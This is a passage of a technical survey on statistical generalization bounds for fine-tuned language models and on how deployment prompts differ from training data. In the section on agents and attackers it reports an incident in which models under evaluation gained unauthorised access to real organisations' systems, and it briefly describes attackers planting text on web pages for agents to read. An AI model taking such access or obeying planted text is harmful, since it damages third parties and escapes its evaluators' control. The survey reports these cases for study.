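For example, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and the temperature is 1. The scores can then be the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.22 and −1.61. If the noise is 0.1 for "yes" and 1.2 for "no", the sums are −0.12 and −0.41, so the program picks "yes". If an update then lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.6, the same noise gives sums of −0.41 and 0.28, so the program picks "no".

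An analyst could draw the sampling noise for a whole response in advance, with one random number for each vocabulary entry at each position. The prompt, the noise and the model then determine the response and its reward. A prompt together with its noise can be treated like a document in pretraining, because the distribution of each doesn't depend on the model.

Let h be the update that turns the base model into the fine-tuned one, and let C be the number of bits in its compressed file. The analyst has m independent prompts from ρ and n responses to each. Theorem 1 of Zhu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1−δ, every update h satisfies

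expected reward ≥ measured reward − Δ · (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

The expected reward is the average over prompts drawn from ρ and responses sampled from the updated model. Δ is the width of the reward's range, which is 1 for right-or-wrong grading.

The proof splits the gap between measured and expected reward into two errors. The prompt error is how much the model's expected reward on the m sampled prompts differs from its expected reward under ρ. The generation error arises because the analyst sees only n responses per prompt instead of the full distribution. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound limit each error separately. The prompt error accounts for the 1 in the brackets and the generation error for the 1/√n. With 64 responses per prompt, the generation error adds one eighth as much to the penalty as the prompt error does. More responses would reduce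 only the generation error.

The reparameterization lets the theorem cover even noise that influenced the choice of model. If the analyst generates all the responses after training, a simpler argument also works. Each model has a definite expected reward on each prompt, so the ordinary compression bound limits the error from sampling prompts. Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed model then limits the error from sampling responses.

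The same construction covers models that use tools, if the tools are predictable. In one task, the model may query a database for up to five turns. The database always returns the same result for the same query, so the prompt, the noise and the model still determine the whole exchange. A tool with random outputs needs its own noise variable, whose distribution must not depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues exclude live tools and environments that change between training and deployment, so the theorem would not cover a web search engine, whose results differ from month to month.

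### Updates smaller than a kilobyte

The experiments use Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The file contains only the update, not the base model, but even a rank-1 LoRA update was too large for a non-vacuous bound. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained in stages. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA. They then trained a student with only 3,984 trainable numbers, 16 in each of 249 parts of the network, to match the teacher's token probabilities on responses the student wrote. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of the teachers' accuracy. Training the same small student directly by reinforcement learning gave bounds that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those from staged training.

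The table lists the number of prompts and the size of the update in each domain. The last two columns follow from the theorem at 95 percent confidence.

| Domain | Prompts | Update (bits) | Prompt error (points) | Total penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
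| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The total includes 2.2 points because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 random prompts from each pool, with 64 responses to each, rather than on the whole pool. These totals agree with their report that the bounds lie 6 to 11 points below the students' accuracy. The bounds are also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the certificates show a real improvement if the theorem's assumptions hold.

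The largest improvement was in text-to-SQL, where the model translates a question into a database query. The base model solved only about 5 percent of these tasks. Some of the gain may come from learning the strict format required for answers.

A simpler test on held-out prompts would have given a tighter guarantee. Each training run had 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 prompts, less than 3 percent of the smallest pool. If the developers had set aside 4,096 prompts before training, they could have tested the finished model on them without a complexity penalty. Zhu and colleagues' second theorem covers such a test and still gives a penalty of 2.4 points for 64 responses per prompt. As with LLaMA and Amber, the complexity penalty is needed only if nobody knows which data influenced the model.

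The experiments do not show that updates to much larger models would compress as well. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since many deployed models are orders of magnitude larger than the ones tested.

### What are the prompts a sample of?

Both theorems assume that the prompts are independent draws from some distribution ρ. Zhu and colleagues state this assumption without arguing for it, and they take their prompts from existing public collections. The general-knowledge pool combines seven collections, including medical questions, legal tasks and logic puzzles. Each contributes as many questions as its makers gathered, and adding an eighth would have changed the proportions, so it is hard to say what another draw from ρ would be.

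Defining ρ as the uniform distribution over the pool would make the m prompts in the theorem the entire population, and the bound would add no information beyond the accuracy measured on the 4,096 random prompts.

The 2,544,390 text-to-SQL questions are also grouped by database, with an average of about 153 questions for each of the 16,583 databases. If the databases are independent draws with equal numbers of questions, but questions about the same database may depend on each other in any way, then m is 16,583 and the prompt error grows from 3.3 to 41 points. The certified accuracy would fall from about 56 to about 18 percent, still well above the base model's accuracy.

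Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds apply only if the prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the training prompts. This may be a reasonable approximation for a company that trains a model on its own database queries and then uses it for similar queries. Training prompts taken from exams are much less likely to match what users ask.

### Had the base model already seen the prompts?

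The prior must also be independent of the prompts. Zhu and colleagues assign prior weights to updates of Qwen3.5-4B, so the base model's 4 billion parameters add nothing to C. This is valid only if the prompts did not influence those parameters. The prompt collections were public by 2025 and the Qwen team released the model in February 2026, so its pretraining data may include many of the prompts and their answers. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this.

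In an extreme case, suppose the base model has memorised the answers to all 456,285 mathematics problems but gives them only after an update that takes 100 bits to describe. The updated model then answers all of these problems correctly. The total penalty is about 3 points, so its certified accuracy is 97 percent, yet it might fail on every new problem. The bound leaves out the description of the base model, which stores the answers. The sample has influenced the prior, as in the earlier example of an analyst who chooses the prior after training.

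Including the base model in the description would restore the guarantee but make it useless. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the file would have 8 billion bits. The penalty for the mathematics pool would then be about 88, and any penalty above 1 makes the guarantee vacuous.

The actual overlap is unknown, and its effect is probably much smaller than in this example. Any memorised answers the base model already gave would have raised its accuracy too, so they could not explain the improvement. But reinforcement learning might make memorised answers easier for the model to retrieve, and accuracy on the same pool cannot distinguish this from better reasoning.

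A better check would use problems written after the base model's training data was collected. The theorem for separate test sets covers this case, because such problems cannot have influenced either the base model or the update. Zhu and colleagues used that theorem to test each student on the other three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations, the certified accuracy was higher than the base model's. Training on mathematics raised the bound for general knowledge to 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, whereas training on text-to-SQL left the bound for mathematics 4 points below the base model's accuracy. But these test prompts come from the same public collections, so the results don't rule out memorisation during pretraining.

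### Choosing prompts and writing prompts

Developers often change which prompts a model trains on as it improves. If the prompts come from a fixed pool, this does not affect the bound, just as reordering, repeating or skipping documents in pretraining does not. The analyst only has to measure the reward on the whole pool or a random sample of it, rather than on the prompts that training used most often.

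Filtering the pool before training is also harmless, but the guarantee then applies to the distribution of the filtered prompts. The Olmo developers dropped the prompts that their 7B model already solved reliably, which produced a narrower ρ that stayed the same throughout the stage. A success rate would be lower under this ρ than under the original, because the easiest prompts are missing.

Writing new prompts in response to the model is different because the model then influences ρ. Suppose a program writes problems and adjusts their difficulty until the current model solves half of them. The measured success rate will stay at about 50 percent throughout training, however much the model improves.

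Gumbel-max reparameterization makes the distribution of the sampling noise independent of the model, but the prompts still depend on the model. A martingale inequality could bound the difference between the measured rewards and the expected rewards under the successive prompt distributions. This would be a guarantee about the training process, not about how the final policy performs on prompts from any single distribution. Prompts can depend on a released model in a similar way, because users react to it.

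### Reward models trained on older outputs

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their judgments. The policy then learns from the reward model's scores. People judged responses from earlier models, but the reward model has to score responses from the current policy.

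Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse this mismatch for a finished policy. They assume that every response has a true reward r* between 0 and 1, which the reward model's score r̂ approximates. The reward model's training data follow the law

D_train(x, y) = ρ_label(x) · π_ref(y|x)

where ρ_label is the law of the prompts in the comparisons and π_ref is the earlier policy, or a mixture of several. The current policy's outputs follow D_θ.

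Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from π_ref. The penalty is β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so it is large for responses that have become much more probable. To keep rare responses from dominating training, developers clip the logarithm to between −c and c. The objective is the average reward minus the penalty.

An analyst can estimate the objective from a sample of prompts and responses, with r̂ in place of r* and with the clipped penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the estimate differs from the true objective by at most the sum of three errors:

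- The sampling error comes from the limited number of prompts and responses.
- The reward shift error is the average difference between r̂ and r* on the current policy's outputs.
- The clipping error is β times the average amount that clipping removes from the logarithm.

Collecting more prompts and responses reduces only the sampling error. With β = 0.1, c = 10 and four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, that error is at most 0.067 with 95 percent confidence. For a fixed total number of responses, this bound is lowest with one response per prompt, because additional responses to the same prompts don't reduce the prompt error. A smaller c also lowers the bound but increases the clipping error.

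If developers choose among saved versions of the policy by their scores on the test prompts, a PAC-Bayes version of the theorem corrects for this. Choosing among 100 versions adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to a term inside the square roots of the sampling error. The prior must again be independent of the test prompts and responses. This correction has no effect on the reward shift error, which has a limit of its own:

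| average of r̂ − r* under D_θ | ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √( average of (r̂ − r*)² under D_train )

The first factor, the coverage coefficient, limits how much the reward model's error can grow on the current policy's outputs. The second factor is the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution. Let w(x, y) = D_θ(x, y) / D_train(x, y), the ratio of the probability of prompt x and response y under the current policy's distribution to their probability under the training distribution. The coverage coefficient is computed from the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of (w − 1)² under D_train.

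The proof rewrites the average error under D_θ as an average under D_train, with each error weighted by w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this weighted average is at most the product of the root mean squares of w and the error. The mean square of w is 1 + χ² because w has mean 1.

For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, A and B. The earlier policy wrote A 99 percent of the time. The reward model scores A correctly but gives B a score of 1 when its true reward is 0. The mean squared error is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1, so the reward model looks accurate. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of B to 50 percent because B scores well. The coverage coefficient is now about 5.02, so the inequality limits the average error to 0.502, which is close to the actual average error of 0.5.

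The inequality requires D_train to give positive probability to everything the current policy can produce, and χ² to be finite. If the earlier policy could never have written B, the training data would contain no information about B's reward, and the inequality would give no limit. A language model usually gives every token some probability, so the condition may hold formally even when the comparisons include nothing similar to the new responses.

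The coefficient can still be too large to be useful, because it grows quickly with the length of the response. Suppose a response contains a series of independent choices between two words, and training shifts the probabilities for each choice from 50–50 to 66–34. Each choice multiplies 1 + χ² by about 1.10, so the coefficient is 2.7 after 20 choices and about 130 after 100. With a root mean squared error of 0.1, the limit exceeds 1 after 48 choices, which makes it vacuous. A response of several thousand tokens can contain many more choices than that, though the actual error may remain small if the word choices have little to do with the reward model's errors.

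The prompts in the comparisons can also differ from those the policy receives. Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a policy coefficient, with the latter calculated for the worst prompt. If medical questions make up 1 percent of the prompts in the comparisons and 10 percent of those the policy receives, with no other difference, the prompt coefficient is 1.35. This is small compared with the effect of a policy that has changed many word choices.

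Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses would bring D_train closer to D_θ, but further reinforcement learning would move them apart again. Nobody can evaluate the whole limit in practice, because the mean squared error is measured against the true reward, and human comparisons show only which response people preferred. Tang and colleagues therefore give a theoretical explanation of where errors arise, but they do not certify a particular model.

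### When the steps of a rollout depend on each other

In these theorems, a rollout counts as one observation, so its steps may depend on each other in any way. Most reinforcement learning research outside language models concerns agents that receive a reward at every step, such as simulated robots. For these agents, 500 steps of one rollout could provide more information than a single observation if later steps depend little on earlier ones.

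Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a bound that uses this. The mixing time, t_mix, measures how many steps a process needs to forget where it started. For T rollouts of H steps each, with probability at least 1−δ,

expected return ≥ measured return − r_max · √( (1 − γ^(2H)) / (T · (1 − γ²)) · t_mix · (KL + ln(√2/δ)) )

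The return is the sum of a rollout's rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. The bound applies to a policy whose parameters are drawn at random from a distribution around the trained values, and KL measures how far that distribution is from the prior.

If the rollouts come from another policy, the analyst multiplies each return by the ratio of the rollout's probabilities under the new and old policies. The coverage coefficient depends on the same kind of ratio. A few rollouts with very large ratios could dominate the estimate, so in practice analysts cap the ratios. Returns are never negative here, so capping can only lower the estimate's expected value, and the result remains a valid lower bound.

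Zitouni and colleagues tested the bound on four tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move. After every 20,000 training steps, they collected 100 new rollouts of up to 500 steps from the current policy, using some to adjust the policy and the rest to compute the certificate. The certified return rose along with the measured return, and the policies learned about as well as those trained with a standard method. Each certificate applies only to the policy measured at that point, not to the whole training process. The policies were small networks with two layers of 256 units, not language models.

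The certificate is only as reliable as the estimate of t_mix. Zitouni and colleagues estimate t_mix from the correlation between rewards at different steps, and warn that an estimate that is too low makes the certificate overconfident. They therefore use the highest estimate so far, which is safer but loosens the bound.

When the mixing time t_mix is long, a bound that depends on it loses its advantage over counting each rollout as one observation. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 steps, a standard PAC-Bayes bound on whole rollouts is tighter once t_mix exceeds roughly 100, and it doesn't require an estimate of t_mix.

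A language model's rollouts may well have long mixing times, because the earlier text stays in the context. For example, a wrong assumption in the first line of a proof can invalidate every line after it. For such rollouts, only the number of independent prompts counts, however many tokens the model writes for each. An agent that works without interruption and keeps a permanent memory may provide only one rollout, which is too few for either bound.

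## Can deployment prompts be treated as draws from a training distribution?

After release, a model's inputs come from users and other software. A bound computed on training data covers these inputs only if they resemble random draws from that data. Studies of usage logs from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how closely they do.

### What people send to chatbots

Mathematics and Python problems make up 54 percent of the examples in Olmo's Think instruction set, but users of general chatbots mostly ask for other things. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of conversations, while programming made up a relatively small share. The Olmo developers may still be right to include so much mathematics, since it could improve a model's reasoning on other subjects. But an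 average loss over their set gives more than half its weight to prompts that most users seldom send.

The mix also differs between services. The company OpenRouter passes requests from developers and other users to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed its records and found that coding and creative role-play were especially popular. The contrast with ChatGPT casts doubt on their description of this traffic as representative of how people use language models. Their topic labels also come from only about 0.25 percent of prompts, and the classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each.

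Languages and local needs add to the mismatch. Olmo's filters removed non-English web pages, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes languages with little online text as dramatically underrepresented in web-scale training data. Users are spread much more widely, with over half of OpenRouter's use coming from outside the United States, judging by billing addresses. A second study titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In each country, personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations and coursework was about as common as work, but people used the product for different local needs.

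The mix of prompts can change within months. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary by the United Nations University, puts the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work at over 70 percent, up from 53 percent a year earlier. A shift between such broad categories may have little effect on a model's average error. If a model erred on 10 percent of work messages and 20 percent of the others, its overall error rate would rise by only about 1.7 percentage points. The effect could be much larger if the prompts within each category also became harder.

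Usage can change in different directions on different services. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares Microsoft's Bing Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. In Bing Copilot, the number of user messages per conversation and the complexity of those messages both rose by a factor of about 1.5. In WildChat, the number of messages and the length of English sentences fell slightly, and the share of information gathering fell from 22.7 to 11.3 percent.

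Even within a single log, the distribution depends on what counts as a data point. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which also uses WildChat, reports an average of 1.08 turns for conversations that request an image and 1.35 for those that request a translation, while conversations about learning or personal advice tend to be longer. Counting messages instead of conversations therefore gives more weight to learning and personal advice.

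No public log is a random sample of everything people send to chatbots. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella complain that the large providers release only summary statistics, which outsiders cannot re-analyse. The public collections contain conversations that users agreed to share. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that the prompts visitors choose may be biased. Meng's identity implies that even a log of millions of prompts could noticeably underestimate a model's error rate if people were slightly more willing to share conversations that went well.

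### Training on one group and testing on another

A difference between two sets of prompts matters for a guarantee only if it affects the loss. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested for such an effect with English prompts that WildChat users sent between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by time, user type (early or late adopters, with low, medium or high use) and location. They then fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one part of the data and tested them on another.

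GPT-4o judged whether each model or an "oracle" gave the better response. The oracle was the same base model fine-tuned on other prompts from the part of the data used for testing. The table also shows MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, with values near 1 meaning very similar.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won against the oracle |
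|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a "73% average loss", meaning the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73 percent fall in quality. The disadvantage over time was modest, but the design probably understates it because the oracle's training data also included all the earlier months.

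The results for users and locations are much worse, but they may overstate the effect of a change in the kind of prompt. Frequent users often reused a template with small changes. If versions of one template were in both the oracle's training set and the test set, the oracle had an advantage it would not have had with new users, even if no exact prompt appeared in both. Language may also have affected the results, since one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French, although the researchers meant to keep only English ones.

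MAUVE does not predict these losses well. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often across user types as across periods. A developer therefore can't use a similarity score to predict how much a model's error rate will rise. Larger models trained on more varied data might lose less than these did. Still, a random split of logged prompts, which gives a MAUVE of 0.96, is an easier test than a new group of users.

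### Agents and attackers

When a model works as an agent, most of what it reads may come from its tools: web pages, file contents, error messages and the results of its own commands. Aubakirova and colleagues report that this use is increasing, but they had no access to the text of the requests, so they couldn't examine what the models read.

The law of an agent's context has three parts. Users supply the first request x, the model chooses actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and the environment returns outputs o₁, o₂ and so on. With cₛ for everything in the context before step s, the probability of a context after t steps is

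ρ(x) · Π π_θ(aₛ | cₛ) · E(oₛ | cₛ, aₛ)

where the product runs over the t steps, ρ is the law of the requests, π_θ is the policy and E is the law of the environment's outputs. Training and deployment can share the same ρ and π_θ and still differ in E. In many of Olmo's tool-use conversations, for example, language models wrote the tool outputs, whereas a deployed agent receives outputs from real software.

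Small differences in E accumulate over many steps. Suppose each tool output has an independent 2 percent chance of being a kind that never occurred in training. After 50 steps, 64 percent of contexts contain at least one such output. A certificate for short tasks would therefore provide little assurance about long ones, even with the same users and tools.

Evaluators can also be wrong about which environment they are testing in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The evaluation prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. Much of the time, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. An average over these runs would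 therefore not have estimated the models' behaviour in a sealed simulation. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, so a random sample of 1,000 would have missed all six about 96 percent of the time.

Attackers violate the assumption of random draws because they look for prompts on which the model fails. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 prompts from its test distribution. An attacker who finds one such prompt can send it a thousand times and share it with others. The model may fail every time, even though its certified average failure rate remains correct for the test distribution. Attackers can also place text on web pages that an agent is likely to read, so even a trustworthy user's task may involve hostile input.

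### A service with stable users

Treating deployment prompts as draws from a training distribution is most reasonable for a narrow service with a fixed group of users whose prompts the provider logs. Suppose an insurer's 200 claims handlers use a model to summarise accident reports, and the provider stores every request. The provider can test the model on a random sample of last month's requests, and the result applies to all of that month's requests, which are a finite population.

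Applying the result to next month requires an assumption about change. Let R be the error rate on last month's requests, and suppose that a share s of next month's requests will be of a new kind, while the rest follow the old distribution. The new error rate is then at most

(1 − s) · R + s

because the model can do no worse than fail on every new request. With R = 4 percent and s = 5 percent, the limit is 8.8 percent. The provider can check whether a value of s is plausible by comparing earlier months, though past stability doesn't guarantee that the next month will be similar. A storm could bring in thousands of flood claims.

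If the insurer extends the service to another company, the 200 handlers become a sample of the users, and the effective sample size shrinks, as it did for the prompts written by 50 authors.

The prompts sent to a specialised model are not necessarily stable. Seegmiller and Preum expect smaller models with dedicated user bases, such as those for customer service or medical dialogue, to be particularly prone to shifts, since new users can change the mix of prompts. A general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may have steadier averages, but those averages are less informative about any particular group of users.

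### What counts as "in distribution"?

Researchers often call an input "in distribution" if it resembles the training data and "out of distribution" if it doesn't. For a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, an X-ray is clearly out of distribution. The boundary is much harder to draw for a model trained on a large part of the web.

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) used a literal definition in *LMD3*. They divided the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models, into about 3.5 billion segments and counted only those segments as in distribution. This definition matches the support of the sampler, but it excludes almost every new prompt, even a simple question in a user's own words, while including an obscure page footer from the corpus.

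A definition based on a data-generating distribution can fail in the opposite way. If that distribution gives every possible string a nonzero probability, every prompt is in distribution, including random characters. Both definitions are exact, but neither separates the prompts a model handles well from those it handles badly.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also used a graded measure. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The density of the training data around a prompt q is then

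density(q) = (1/n) · Σ K(xᵢ, q)

where the sum runs over the n training texts and K is a similarity that falls as the distance between two embeddings grows. In one experiment, they added paraphrases of 1,000 test questions to a fine-tuning set. The density around those questions rose, and so did the model's accuracy on them.

The measure was less reliable for pretraining data. When density was calculated from only the nearest training texts, the model predicted texts in denser regions slightly better. When it was calculated from a random subset of training texts, the model predicted texts in denser regions worse. The result also depends on the embedding model and on how quickly K falls with distance. Density can help explain why a model does well on certain questions, but it does not provide the probability that a bound requires.

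Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) consider it difficult to define truly out-of-distribution data for models with massive pretraining. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, they therefore trained a model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a small corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4. They assumed that these stories contain no typos, so a misspelled word is out of distribution for this model.

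They then examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are usually active at once. When every word in a story had a typo, nearly 30 percent more features became active than for the clean text. Suresh and colleagues combine the number and rarity of active features with the autoencoder's reconstruction error to score how unusual an input is for the model. In larger models, the method also flagged successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

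Such a score measures a model's response to an input, not the probability of the input in its training data. It also depends on the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on chatbot conversations, so a high score means an input is unusual compared with those conversations, not with Llama's pretraining corpus.

Typos are another familiar kind of input that can cause errors. A model trained on web text has certainly seen many of them. Yet when Suresh and colleagues put typos into 5 percent of the words in the MMLU questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent.

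### Prompts with little or no probability

A low average loss does not constrain how a model behaves on prompts that the training distribution never produces. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with an artificial language whose strings, such as "ab" and "aaabbb", follow two rules. Each string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b.

The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it cannot begin any string in the language and has probability zero. A completion can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's, which makes three of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on ordinary strings from the language and tested it on impossible prompts of eight letters. Averaged over 20 training runs, its completions satisfied the first rule in 43.7 percent of cases, compared with zero before training.

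They also trained two other versions with an additional objective, one using helpful examples of how to continue impossible prompts and the other using misleading examples. All three models reached the same minimal test loss on ordinary strings, so testing them on any number of random strings from the language could not distinguish them. But on the impossible prompts, their continuations followed the first rule at very different rates.

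The reason lies in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with a model q when the true distribution is p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

A string with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model does with it. Reizinger and colleagues therefore attribute the 43.7 percent to inductive biases, the tendencies of the architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others. A compression bound would not reveal the differences between the three models either, because it limits only the average loss over ordinary strings.

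If we think of the web as a sample from a wider distribution, real prompts arguably rarely have a probability of exactly zero. The second result of Reizinger and colleagues covers this case. It concerns in-context learning, where a prompt contains several worked examples followed by a new question of the same kind. They model text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which the text depends on hidden states that change from token to token. Earlier work had proved that a language model that matches this distribution p exactly gives the right answer when the prompt contains enough examples.

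Reizinger and colleagues prove that a nearly identical model can fail. For every ε > 0, once the prompt has enough examples, there is a distribution q with

KL(p‖q) ≤ ε

that gives the wrong answer to the new question. A long series of such examples is very improbable under p, so q can differ from p there at almost no cost in average loss.

A model can do badly on a rare kind of prompt with little effect on its average loss. Suppose a certain kind of prompt has a probability of one in a million, and the model gives the correct next token after it a probability of 1/1024 instead of nearly 1. This adds ten bits of loss on those prompts but only 0.00001 bits to the average. The bounds for real language models have penalty terms thousands of times larger than that increase.

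The theorem proves only that such a q exists, not that training would produce it. In practice, language models often learn from examples in their prompts. Low average loss alone does not guarantee this ability, so the explanation must include the inductive biases of training.

### Does a broad corpus cover every prompt?

A learning-theoretic guarantee depends on how often each type of prompt occurs in training, not just whether it occurs. So even if a web-scale corpus contains something like almost any prompt, that doesn't make all prompts effectively in distribution. Broad training data probably still helps with unusual prompts.

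Suppose a type of prompt has a probability of one in a million in training and 1 percent in deployment, and that training and deployment are otherwise alike, including in which prompts of this type occur. The coverage inequality from the analysis of reward models applies to any loss. The ratio w of deployment to training probability is 10,000 for this type and about 0.99 for everything else. The coverage coefficient is the root mean square of w under the training distribution:

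√( 10⁻⁶ · 10,000² + 0.98 ) ≈ 10

If the model fails on every prompt of this type and on no others, its error rate in training is one in a million. The root mean squared error is 0.001, so the inequality limits the error rate in deployment to about 1 percent. The actual rate in deployment is also about 1 percent, 10,000 times the rate in training.

The inequality can be much looser. If a model's training error rate is 1 percent, its root mean squared error is 0.1, and the inequality limits its deployment error rate only to about 100 percent. But the deployment error rate could not exceed 2 percent, because the rare type makes up only 1 percent of deployment prompts. The average over all users is therefore fairly safe in this example, but users who send the rare type have no more protection than the law firm that wants a model only for contracts.

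If a company built a service around a task that hardly occurs in the training data, half of the deployment prompts might be of the rare type. The coefficient would then be about 500, and the average error rate could rise by up to 50 percentage points.

Random tests on training data would probably miss the weakness. If a type of example has a probability of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 training documents has a 99 percent chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 deployment prompts would contain about 100 if that type makes up 1 percent of deployment prompts.

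The calculation groups prompts into types. If it used individual long prompts, most of which never occur in the corpus, w would be infinite and the inequality would give no limit. Grouping makes w finite, but it requires assuming that the model does equally well on the training and deployment prompts within each type. The experiment with typos suggests that small differences in wording can break this assumption.

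### When a model changes its own prompts

Even real prompts sampled in the month before a release may not match those from the month after, because users react to the new model. The theory of performative prediction studies such effects. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, and gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road after a concert. If enough drivers follow the recommendation, the road becomes congested and the prediction is wrong.

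The distribution map D(θ) assigns to each set of model parameters θ the law of the inputs that this model will encounter after release. This differs from the joint law D_θ in reinforcement learning, where the responses changed and the prompts did not. The performative risk of a model is its average loss over the distribution that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

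Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on input z. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk under D(θ), so retraining on the new data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Suppose a developer tests three candidate chatbots on existing logs, in which 10 percent of prompts are hard. Prompts after release could differ greatly from those in the logs, because users would adjust what they ask to what the chatbot can do.

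| Model | Error on easy prompts | Error on hard prompts | Error on existing logs | Hard prompts after release | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 50% | 22.5% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 11.5% | 70% | 20.5% |
| C | 6% | 90% | 14.4% | 1% | 6.8% |

A scores best on the existing logs but has the highest performative risk. If the developer released A and then chose the best model for the new prompts, it would choose B. B is stable because it is still the best of the three when 70 percent of prompts are hard. C is performatively optimal, but only because it fails so often on hard prompts that users stop sending them. A low performative risk therefore doesn't always mean that a model is useful.

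There is some evidence that users of real chatbots react this way. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that individual participants used ChatGPT for increasingly diverse topics, and that this diversity rose markedly after the release of GPT-4o. They also used it more often for sensitive subjects such as health.

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change, 14.9 percentage points, was a shift from stating the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. This is too large to be sampling error, which would be about 2 points for independent prompts. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer.

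Neither study isolates the effect of the model. Users also gained experience, new people joined, and different people may have chosen to share their conversations. Seegmiller and Preum saw a different tendency in a small set of examples from the 2023 and 2024 WildChat data, where later prompts were longer and had more explicit instructions. The studies support the idea that prompts change along with models, but they don't reveal D(θ) for an unreleased model.

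Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove generalization bounds for this situation. In their framework, the next distribution depends on both the current one and the released model:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}, θ_t)

where d_t is the distribution in round t and the transition map Tr is unknown. The bounds cover cases where the model affects only the people in the sample, only the wider population, or both. They limit the model's risk after the population has reacted and also its excess risk, the difference between that risk and the lowest risk any model in the class could achieve on the changed population.

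In the worst case, people in the sample behave in ways that confirm the model's predictions, while the wider population behaves in ways that contradict them. For example, a chatbot's test users might learn to phrase their requests in ways that suit the model, which makes it look better than it is. The public might then send it harder tasks.

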